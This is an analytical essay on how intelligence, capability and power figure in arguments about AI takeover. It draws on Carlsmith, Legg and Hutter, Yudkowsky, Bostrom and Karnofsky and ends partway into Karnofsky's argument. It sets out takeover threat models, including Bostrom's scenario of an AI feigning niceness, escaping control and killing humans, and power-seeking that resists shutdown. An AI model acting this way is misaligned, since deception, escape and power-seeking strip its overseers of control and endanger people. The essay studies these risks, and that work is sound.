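# Intelligence, capability and power in arguments about AI risk

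## What the three words mean and where the takeover argument uses them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control that humans can no longer take back. Arguments that this could happen usually go from a system's intelligence (how well it thinks) to its capability (what tasks it can do), and then to its power (what it controls). People tend to blur these words in everyday speech, since clever people are often capable and capable people sometimes gain power. Much of the disagreement about takeover is over how far intelligence leads to capability, and capability to power.

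### Intelligence, capability and power

Intelligence is cognitive ability, such as learning, predicting, reasoning and planning. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses the word for a loose cluster of such abilities. By "more intelligent than humans" he means only better at those things, and he explicitly excludes any broader notion such as achieving objectives. Some other authors define intelligence as success at reaching goals. By that definition, but not by Carlsmith's, a system shows intelligence just by growing rich in pursuit of its goals. A cluster of abilities has no single scale, but he thinks comparison is still possible, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many respects.

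Capability is what a system can reliably do on a stated kind of task, under stated conditions and with stated tools. "Translates commercial contracts from Polish into English, given a dictionary of legal terms" describes a capability, whereas "good with languages" is closer to a remark about intelligence. The conditions matter because a model that can reconcile a company's accounts with the ledger cannot do so without it, however well it reasons. In the conceptual study *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against inferring capability, or the lack of it, from a single test. A strong score on a reasoning test does not establish that a system can plan or use tools reliably, and several moderate abilities may suffice for effective action once someone combines them in a suitable workflow.

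Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes in the world with the resources, access and authority one actually has. A surgeon whose licence lapsed last month still has the knowledge and skill to take out an appendix, but she can't do it now because she no longer has access to an operating theatre and a team.

Three further terms come between capability and power. Agency means choosing and carrying out actions in pursuit of a goal over time. A system that chooses each step after looking at the result of the last one shows more agency than one that answers a question and stops. Access covers the accounts, tools, networks, money and machines that a system can use, and authority is the recognized right to decide or act on behalf of a person or an organization. People often have one without the other. A thief with a stolen password has access without authority, and a finance director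 who forgets her password keeps her authority but loses access until the password is reset. The deployer, meaning the person or organization that puts an AI system to use and sets its task, usually determines both its access and its authority.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that discussions of agency should distinguish how much freedom a system has to act without human approval from how reliably it uses that freedom. A firm can give broad permissions to a system that performs poorly on long tasks, or keep a very able one under close supervision.

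### Power to, power over, and resources

Political theorists disagree deeply about what power is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) begins by sorting their definitions into two groups. Some define power as a capacity to act, or *power to*. Thomas Hobbes defined it as a person's present means to some future good, and Hanna Pitkin linked the word to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean to be able. Others define power as control over other people, or *power over*. Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

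Philosophers disagree about whether "power to" and "power over" are two concepts or one. Amy Allen and, in his later work, Steven Lukes treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues that "power to" also refers to social relations, so the two phrases describe two aspects of a single concept. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, replies that people's dependence on one another is a substantive fact about them and doesn't change the concept of power as an ability. *The Grammar of Social Power* includes this dependence in its definition of an agent's social power, which is a capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some people and despite the resistance of others. On either account, assessing how much power an AI system has requires asking who would help it and who would resist.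 For example, a system can pay an invoice only if a bank honours its instruction.

Power over others need not harm them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales borrows Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have consented, and the coach's decisions serve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to describe them as disempowered. Bales uses *domination* only for illegitimate power over others.

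Power is also different from the resources that give rise to it, such as money, land, weapons and computers. Measuring power by counting resources is a mistake that Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), called the vehicle fallacy. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is an ingredient, while the power is the whisky's ability to intoxicate, which is greater for some drinkers than others. Likewise, two people with equal bank balances can differ in power if only one knows what to buy, or if nobody will sell to one of them.

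Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy so long as one measures resources relationally. The power of money depends on its distribution. A million dollars gives its owner a lot of power in a village where nobody else has savings, but little in an auction among billionaires. Dowding concludes that strategic considerations, meaning how the actors' positions and choices bear on one another, are part of the concept of power. Iris Marion Young, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, objected to the idea that power is a stuff people hold in larger or smaller amounts, because she took it to be a relation that exists only in action. On all three views, a list of resources is not enough to establish how much power someone has. A list of an AI system's accounts and servers is evidence about its power, but assessing that power also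 requires asking what they would achieve against whatever other parties hold.

Morriss also distinguished *ability* from *ableness*. As Pansardi explains it, ability covers all the outcomes that someone could bring about if certain conditions held, and ableness covers the narrower set that they can bring about under actual conditions. She would drop the word "ableness" because it is what she means by power. For AI systems, capability, with its stated conditions and tools, resembles ability in Morriss's sense, and power in the actual world resembles ableness. A laboratory that tests a model with a set of tools measures its capability. How much of that capability becomes power outside the test depends on whether the model has those tools there.

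### The takeover argument

Authors divide the takeover argument into steps in different ways. Carlsmith's version has six premises, including one about the incentives to build and deploy the AI systems it describes. The simplified version below lists the steps in order, with the word that each one relies on.

1. AI becomes more intelligent than people. (Intelligence.)
2. It therefore becomes more capable than people at tasks that matter, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. (Capability.)
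3. It therefore can gain power. (Power, in the sense of power to.)
4. Having misaligned goals, it does so. (Power again, now with agency and goals.)
5. Humans cannot reverse this. (Power over, and a comparison between what the AI systems control and what people still control.)

A *misaligned* system has goals, or behaviour that comes from goals, that its developers or users did not intend. The argument uses "therefore" twice, but neither conclusion follows without a further premise. The later steps also need further premises.

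Inferring capability from intelligence requires an empirical premise that performance on the tasks in question rises with cognitive ability and that nothing else limits it. This is clearly true of board games. Playing Go requires only the position and some computing time, and AI systems surpassed the best human players years ago. Developing a new medicine also requires laboratories, volunteers and months of waiting to observe the drug's effects. Better reasoning may reduce the number of trials, but how much it can do so varies by task.

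The move from capability to power assumes either that skill at the tasks in step 2 brings in resources, access and authority, or that people hand these over for reasons of their own. Carlsmith gives a counterexample to any simple rule that the more intelligent party ends up in charge. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of the mice was never in their hands. He still takes the worry about AI seriously, and he finds some writers' argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent suggestive but far from airtight. Bales's sketch of how AI might come to power also relies on more than ability. The systems outperform people in many domains, are very numerous, and already sit inside military and economic systems because people put them there. If that last condition matters most, step 3 could be true of systems that are only moderately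 capable and false of brilliant ones that nobody connects to anything.

The takeover argument needs a premise about motives to get from "can gain power" to "does gain power", and two theses from the literature supply it. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means, such as resources and survival, help with a wide range of final goals. A system that aims to cure a disease and one that aims to corner the market in tin could both use money, and both do better if nobody switches them off. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If this is true, high intelligence does not guarantee that a system wants anything people would want.

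Agency matters here too, because a system that pursues no goals over time has no use for means. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking agent with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread, whereas the agent would be trying to defeat the people who contain it. How hard a system tries to gain power may depend on the scope of its goal. Bales contrasts a trading system whose goal is to advise on a single trade within the next minute with one whose goal is to make ever more money, with no limit on when or how. The second has a far stronger incentive to keep accumulating, and Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will come to have such goals.

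The move from step 4 to step 5 shifts the meaning of "power", though it looks like the easiest step. Bales shows that AI systems gaining power does not by itself imply that people lose it. If one party has "power over" another, someone is by definition subject to that power. "Power to" do something does not require this: a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth and with it the power to do many things, and the patients who recover gain power to do things too. Instrumental convergence is fundamentally a thesis about "power to", because it concerns what helps an agent reach its goals. An argument that moves directly from "AI systems will acquire power" to "humans will be disempowered" therefore uses the word in two senses.

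Bales thinks the gap can be closed, but only with more premises. AI systems might seek power over people because human labour is useful to them or because human interference is a threat. Or they might gain power to do things by taking limited resources, such as land and energy, which would leave less for everyone else. Bales also distinguishes domination from *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, and from *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity no longer shapes the course of civilization. Writers on takeover mostly mean disenfranchisement when they speak of disempowerment, and it can occur without the other two. Bales imagines humanity comfortably controlling most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilization out of the rest of the Milky Way.

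None of this makes the loss of control permanent unless humans keep too little power to win it back. That power includes their laws, their armies, their control of the electricity supply and any AI systems that still work for them. To judge whether it is enough, we have to compare it with the power of the AI systems on the other side, and even a very exact account of those systems' abilities would cover only one side of the comparison.

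### One model, three deployments

Suppose a manufacturing company uses three copies of the same language model in different ways. The copies have the same parameters, which are the numbers set during training. They would score the same, apart from chance variation, on a reasoning test taken without tools under identical conditions, so they are equally intelligent.

In the first deployment, an employee types questions into a chat window. She pastes in an invoice and asks whether the tax is right, and the model replies that the supplier has charged it twice. The model has access only to the conversation, has no authority, and can affect things only through her. It can still have influence, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note of text-only systems in general, people give a recommendation influence when they rely on it. But the model can do nothing further once she closes the window.

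In the second case, the model can read the company's invoices, purchase orders and supplier records, and it places draft payments in a queue for a clerk to approve or reject. Its usable capabilities have grown because it can now match several hundred invoices to their orders, which it could not have done in a chat window containing one invoice, however well it reasoned. It still has formal authority only to propose payments. Its power depends a good deal on the clerk. The model has little power if she checks every draft against the order, but if she approves the whole queue without checking, she gives it most of her own authority, even though nobody decided that she should.

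In the third, the model pays suppliers itself, from an account with a limit of 10 million dollars. It can now pay a bill from start to finish unaided. It can also do things that have little to do with bills, such as renting computers, hiring contractors or paying in advance for steel, unless the bank or the company has blocked them. It now has some power over people too, because a small supplier that earns most of its income from this company has reason to accept whatever terms the model offers. If the model's goal differs from the one the company intended, the money may be gone before anyone checks. But the money is a resource in Morriss's sense, and how much power it gives the model depends on the other parties. Ten million dollars can decide whether a small supplier survives, but it would not noticeably affect the world market for advanced chips.

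So the model's power rose steeply because the company changed its access and authority, while its intelligence stayed the same. A less intelligent model in the third deployment would have more power than a more intelligent one in the first. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that identical models can carry different risks, because cognitive capability does not automatically confer economic, institutional or political power. Intelligence still matters. If the company kept the account fixed but switched to a much better model, the same 10 million dollars might buy considerably more, since the better model would choose its suppliers well and bargain hard. The example also doesn't settle whether a sufficiently intelligent system in the chat window could persuade people to give it an account. People who think it could will see the company's settings as a temporary obstacle, while those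 who doubt it will see them as the main thing to watch.

There are four positions on how intelligence relates to power. The first is that intelligence is the ability to steer outcomes, so a large enough advantage in intelligence is already an advantage in power. The second emphasizes particular capabilities, such as research, strategy and persuasion, that an intelligent system could use to obtain the resources and access it lacks. The third is that power comes from tools, institutions and authority, which intelligence alone does not supply. The fourth is that the power exercised through an AI system belongs to the people and organizations that deploy it.

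## The view that intelligence is the ability to steer outcomes

The first of the four positions defines intelligence by results. It holds that a system is intelligent to the extent that it brings about the outcomes it aims at, across many kinds of situation, regardless of how it does so. The main attraction is that nobody has to decide in advance which mental abilities count. That is hard to decide for machines, because some of the memory and arithmetic tasks in human intelligence tests are trivial for them. An IQ score also only places someone relative to other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated the point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008). He imagines the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane around a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon, with marks for wingspan, when they needed a way to measure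 lift.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. In all ten, a person deals with an environment they do not fully know beforehand and succeeds or fails at something there. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent's intelligence is how well it can reach goals across many different environments. Their definition omits reasoning and planning because they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities. Other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect.

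In their mathematical version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. With heavily biased coins another guess may be better, and a player who keeps count will discover this. The agent's overall score adds up its results in every such environment:

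Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It includes the goal, because it determines what earns a reward.
- Σ means that the sum runs over all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
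- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

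The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but the correct answer on an intelligence test is 10.

The formula ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it does well in only one environment, which has a small weight. A basic learner that records which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every possible environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

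Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results, but their definition still allows an intelligent agent to fail. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player is saying yes every time, but a yes in that round gets the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, because to them intelligence means choosing what is likely to succeed given what one knows.

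Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. The ranking of two agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure the length of descriptions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because, if one agent does better in some environments and a second does better in others, which of them is more intelligent depends on the weights.

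### Optimization power

Yudkowsky came to a similar idea through chess. A weak player facing Kasparov can't predict Kasparov's moves but can predict that he will win. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Yudkowsky generalizes that believing someone is intelligent means expecting the future to rank high in that person's preferences. This belief is useful even to someone who doesn't know how the person will bring that future about.

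The next day's essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), gives a way to measure this. The method is to rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, find the outcome the agent achieved, and calculate the share of outcomes that rank at least as high.

Optimization power in bits = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. An agent that gets the best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which counts as 10 bits because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. The second-best outcome counts as 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good. The 32nd-best counts as 5 bits, the 512th-best as 1, and the worst as 0. Each extra bit halves the target, so 40 bits corresponds to about one chance in a trillion.

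The calculation needs a baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome without the agent's efforts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such proposals, treats the baseline as what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. If the best of the 1,024 outcomes had an even chance of happening anyway, an agent that achieves it scores 1 bit instead of 10.

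The measure uses only the agent's ranking of outcomes, not how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky chose this deliberately, because adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged, so average utility is no use for comparing agents that want different things. The drawback is that an agent's score in bits may not reflect its power. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI that wants only to ensure that a certain coin does not come up heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures the energy of a star) to check that the coin is gone. It scores just under 1 bit, since the coin had about an even chance of not coming up heads anyway. By any ordinary standard, an AI that controls the output of a star is immensely powerful. Its score is low because bits measure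 how narrow a target the agent hit, while its power depends on how many other targets it could have hit.

The number of bits also doesn't match how difficult people find a task. Another commenter, Toby, compares two tasks that each require a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song. Far more strings do that, so success scores fewer bits, although writing the song is plainly harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. It would be the harder task for a searcher who could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed.

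### What counting resources does to the argument

In a comment on the same essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguished this measure from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A later commenter gave the example of a village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He would then have far more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

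Yudkowsky answered that he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits in a single domain. This definition requires solving many kinds of problem and using resources economically. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) divides optimization power by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimization used to make the system. *Economic Definition of Intelligence* supports this with the example of natural selection, which produced eyes and wings but took 3.85 billion years. He thinks human engineers would do overwhelmingly better with the same time and number of experiments.

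The correction also deals with rich fools. Suppose a fool spends 10 million dollars to achieve an outcome worth 20 bits, and a clever person spends 1,000 dollars to achieve one worth 10 bits. The fool's rate is 2 bits per million dollars, and the clever person's is 10,000. But it isn't always clear what counts as a resource. The bank password could count as one, like the money it unlocks, or as knowledge, which clever people use to succeed.

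Hanson thought dividing bits by resources was too crude. He proposed asking how much output rises when one input increases and the others stay the same, as economists do of a factory. Yudkowsky conceded that "divide by resources" was handwaving. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their scores after division are equal, even though the second has hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computing. Yudkowsky suspected that the second mind was better designed. He would accept a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. If one mind does better but also uses more, the ordering may not rank them.

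This correction makes the definition more plausible but removes much of the support for the step from intelligence to power. In the example above, the fool gets the better outcome despite being far less intelligent, because he has 10,000 times as much money. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target* describes intelligence as the quality of an agent's source code and power as the resources available to it. He writes that a really clever agent can beat a stupid one despite a severe handicap, but a stupid agent with powerful nanotechnology beats a clever one with human servants. In the takeover argument, the AI systems start with whatever people have given them, and people hold nearly everything else. To take over, the systems would need an advantage in efficiency large enough to make up for this, or the ability to turn that advantage into more resources, and the definition guarantees neither.

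In another exchange there, which supports the other side, one participant asks whether a new superintelligent AI that can only talk to people has better resources than a person carrying many powerful weapons. He answers that it depends partly on how intelligent each of them is. A line of communication may be far more useful to a brilliant persuader than to a clumsy one. If so, a list of what each side owns can't settle who is ahead, because intelligence affects power both through what an agent does with its resources and through what counts as a resource for it.

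### Yudkowsky and Soares on prediction and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A driver is predicting when she expects a traffic jam at the bridge, and steering when she takes the tunnel to get home by six.

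Their case that this turns into real-world power begins with how far intelligence could exceed the human level. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire only about a hundred times a second. Even if matching a single neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine could still think about 10,000 times faster than a person. Machines would also not need to sleep, and they could copy themselves and exchange experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a strong lead in only one or two respects might be decisive, because small intellectual advantages can quickly compound and become large practical ones. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other peoples without any difference in brain size or structure.

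The speed estimate is a reasonable argument that human thought is far from the physical limit. It is weaker evidence about power, since a system that thinks 10,000 times faster still has to wait for a cell culture to grow or a shipment to arrive. The conquistador example supports the claim that a modest lead can have enormous consequences. But the advantages that Yudkowsky and Soares mention are in science, technology and strategic planning, and the conquistadors' society had built up much of this over centuries. If the brains on both sides were alike, the lead came largely from what the Spanish had inherited and brought with them, which counts as resources by Yudkowsky's own correction.

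### Whether the definition builds in the conclusion

If intelligence is defined as success at reaching goals, part of the step from intelligence to power follows from the definition. Power also involves bringing about outcomes, so concluding that a system could gain power adds little to saying that it is better than people at achieving whatever it aims at. Yudkowsky's requirements for a good definition, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, show how close the two ideas are. One requirement is that an entity able to build its own Dyson sphere should count as highly intelligent. Another is that the definition should give credit for creative shortcuts. Chess forbids a player to pluck the opponent's queen off the board or shoot the opponent, but real life often has no such rule, and he wants those moves to count.

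On this view, the step from intelligence to power is easier to defend, but the premise that AI becomes more intelligent than people is harder to establish. That premise now means that AI systems reach their goals better than people do across a wide range of situations, including some in which people try to stop them. Exam results don't establish this. The invoice-checking model in the chat window could find every tax error and still, like Deep Blue, reach only a narrow goal in one domain. The argument now needs evidence that the systems companies are building are intelligent in this sense, rather than evidence that intelligent systems gain power.

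The step is only partly true by definition, though, because Legg and Hutter's score sums over all computable environments, while power concerns the actual world. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe can add at most 2^(−100), or less than 10^(−30), to an agent's score. A modern economy would presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could fail completely in one and its score would barely change. Legg and Hutter claim that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, but ours may not be among them. Their framework also includes environments in which every action earns the same reward, so intelligence makes no difference there.

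Holders of the view can reply that they never meant the definition to prove that intelligence leads to real-world power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that step in a separate chapter. Legg and Hutter separate the definition of intelligence from tests for it, and compare this to how mathematicians treat randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although in practice they can check for only some kinds. Legg and Hutter argue that the sensible response to imperfect tests is to keep the definition and look for better tests.

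A second reply, from a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, is that a vastly intelligent AI on a disk, with sensors but no way to act, would steer nothing and so would not count as intelligent. Yudkowsky's requirements suggest that the test is what a system would achieve if it had the means. He would deny a high score to anything that could not make a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to make one. This test seems right, and it lets the isolated AI count as brilliant. But that AI still has no power, so one can no longer infer power from intelligence under this definition.

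A different complaint is that the word "intelligence" explains nothing. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, a critic who posts as XiXiDu suggests deleting it. One of his examples is the claim that an AI will use superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. The claim seems to lose nothing without the words "use superhuman intelligence to". He also suggests replacing "intelligence" with "magic" to see whether the sentence conveys any less. Another contributor, Yvain, replies that "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" is informative because it rules out larger numbers, better technology and luck. This is a good answer, but it works only if intelligence excludes numbers and technology, so anyone who gives it can't also count an AI's money and computers as part of its intelligence when arguing that it would win.

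Ruling out luck also takes some care. Another commenter points out that if equally competent generals each fought four evenly matched battles, one in sixteen would win all four by chance. In Yudkowsky's terms that is a 4-bit result, and an army with a few dozen generals should expect to have one or two with that record.

Yudkowsky had set conditions for explanations of this kind in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to say that it wants to, because "it always comes up heads" is shorter and predicts just as much. Treating something as an optimizer is worthwhile only if the improvement in one's predictions outweighs the added complexity. Some of the evidence is used to establish that there is an optimizer, what it wants and how powerful it is. The hypothesis is justified only if it also explains the remaining evidence or, better, predicts it in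 advance. Someone who calls an AI system superintelligent after each success and finds an excuse after each failure doesn't meet this condition, because they haven't predicted any of the results.

The remaining disagreement is about how large an advantage greater intelligence gives. Yvain argues that dogs, chimpanzees and five-year-olds would all make terrible generals, each less terrible than the last, and he sees no reason for the trend to stop at the human average. The commenter who raised the sixteen generals suspects that it may level off, because someone who already understands how the world works gains less from each further insight. Neither has evidence about minds well above the human range. XiXiDu's *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'* says that nobody can estimate the probability or size of an AI's advantage from a concept as vague as intelligence. He compares the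 concept to the word "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts, which the writers put wherever the plot needed a solution, leaving consultants to fill in the rest.

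## The view that particular capabilities lead from intelligence to power

Several writers on AI takeover avoid XiXiDu's complaint about vagueness by naming the abilities they mean. In their view, a system gains power through specific abilities, such as hacking computers or persuading people. Each ability can then be examined separately, and a system might use the abilities it has to obtain the resources and access it lacks.

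### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which names six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives the use of each one:

- **Intelligence amplification:** improving its own intelligence.
- **Strategizing:** achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
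- **Social manipulation:** escaping human control, winning support and getting people to act as it wishes.
- **Hacking:** stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again escaping control.
- **Technology research:** creating weapons, surveillance systems or space transport.
- **Economic productivity:** earning the money to pay for everything else.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that could break into systems no individual hacker could crack might still not qualify, because the world's security teams could together keep it out. It could also lose a superpower without getting worse at anything, if defenders bought better tools.

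An AI wouldn't have to start with all six capabilities. Bostrom suggests that an AI that was very good at AI research could develop social skills for itself. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* adds that an AI with superhuman powers of manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, and that one only as persuasive as a person might do the same with plenty of money, which it could earn or steal. A lead in one field might therefore spread to the others, although both of the commenter's routes depend on researchers agreeing to help.

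Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages. Researchers build a "seed AI" that increasingly helps them improve it. The AI then takes over most of that work, which sets off an "intelligence explosion" and perhaps gives it the superpowers it lacked. Next it secretly makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes human control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the start so they can't oppose it.

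To win at the last stage, the AI needs what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other areas large enough to dominate the world completely. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, points out that whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may need to be safe from present and future attacks. An AI that wiped out both humanity and itself in a war would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

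Someone with such an advantage might decline to use it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that hold people back would not hold back an artificial system. For example, people are reluctant to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it at slightly better odds. This argument depends on what the AI wants, which its abilities alone cannot establish.

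Bostrom also imagines a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. He thinks it could take over much of the accessible universe with quite modest abilities, and that human intelligence would already be enough. If so, people have not done this because they lack patience, coordination and freedom from opponents. An AI in a contested world would also have opponents, however able it was.

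Bostrom argues from human history that greater intelligence would bring large gains in power. He says that humans' mental faculties are only slightly better than those of other species, but that they let humans pass on culture far more effectively and so become dominant. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity, before humans appeared, brought no such gain. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant to a mouse.

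A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* objects instead that if cultural transmission made humans powerful, the ability to watch for in AI may be storing and sharing information rather than general intelligence. The commenter concedes that AI may well be good at this too. Neither objection refutes the list of superpowers, because someone who rejects Bostrom's account of human history can still ask whether an AI could out-hack the rest of the world.

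### Carlsmith's tasks that confer power

In Carlsmith's report, an AI system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when performed at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. This is a lower bar than outperforming all of civilization combined. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system.

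Carlsmith admits that this standard is imprecise, because the tasks that bring power change as technology and society change. Skill in ocean navigation, for example, was very useful in 1500 but is of little use to anyone with a satellite receiver. He also deliberately includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists.

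A system could meet this condition and never seek power, so Carlsmith adds two more. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that the model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

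Carlsmith's argument about instrumental convergence applies only to systems that have both agentic planning and strategic awareness. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has only the first. It plans its moves with a model of the game, so Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner. But the model covers only the Go board, so AlphaGo cannot consider whether more computing power would help it win. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner if it has no objective that the plan serves.

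### Six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith calls systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness "APS" systems. In April 2021 he gave a probability to each of his six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Mainly about | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | Capability and agency | 65% | 65% |
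| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | People's motives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | The systems' goals | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | Seeking power, with some success | 65% | 13.5% |
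| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Power over people | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | The value of the future | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent. Certainty about premise 1, the only one that mainly concerns capability, would have raised Carlsmith's total to about 8 percent. Certainty about premise 5 would have raised it to about 13 percent, so he was less confident that power-seeking systems would win than that anyone could build them.

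He explains premise 5 by comparing the damage in premise 4 with what a takeover requires. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of disempowering everyone. He still thinks a world that had let things go that far would be in serious trouble, so he settles on 40 percent as a compromise.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He had already written in 2021 that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and that low and high guesses for the premises gave totals of about 1 and 40 percent. He also worried that splitting an argument into many steps can lower the total, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. A version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, again came to about 5 percent, but this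 is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Bostrom's AI wins because it is far better than people at something. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems about as capable as people could also win, by outnumbering them. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He sets aside motive by supposing that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and he asks whether those systems would succeed.

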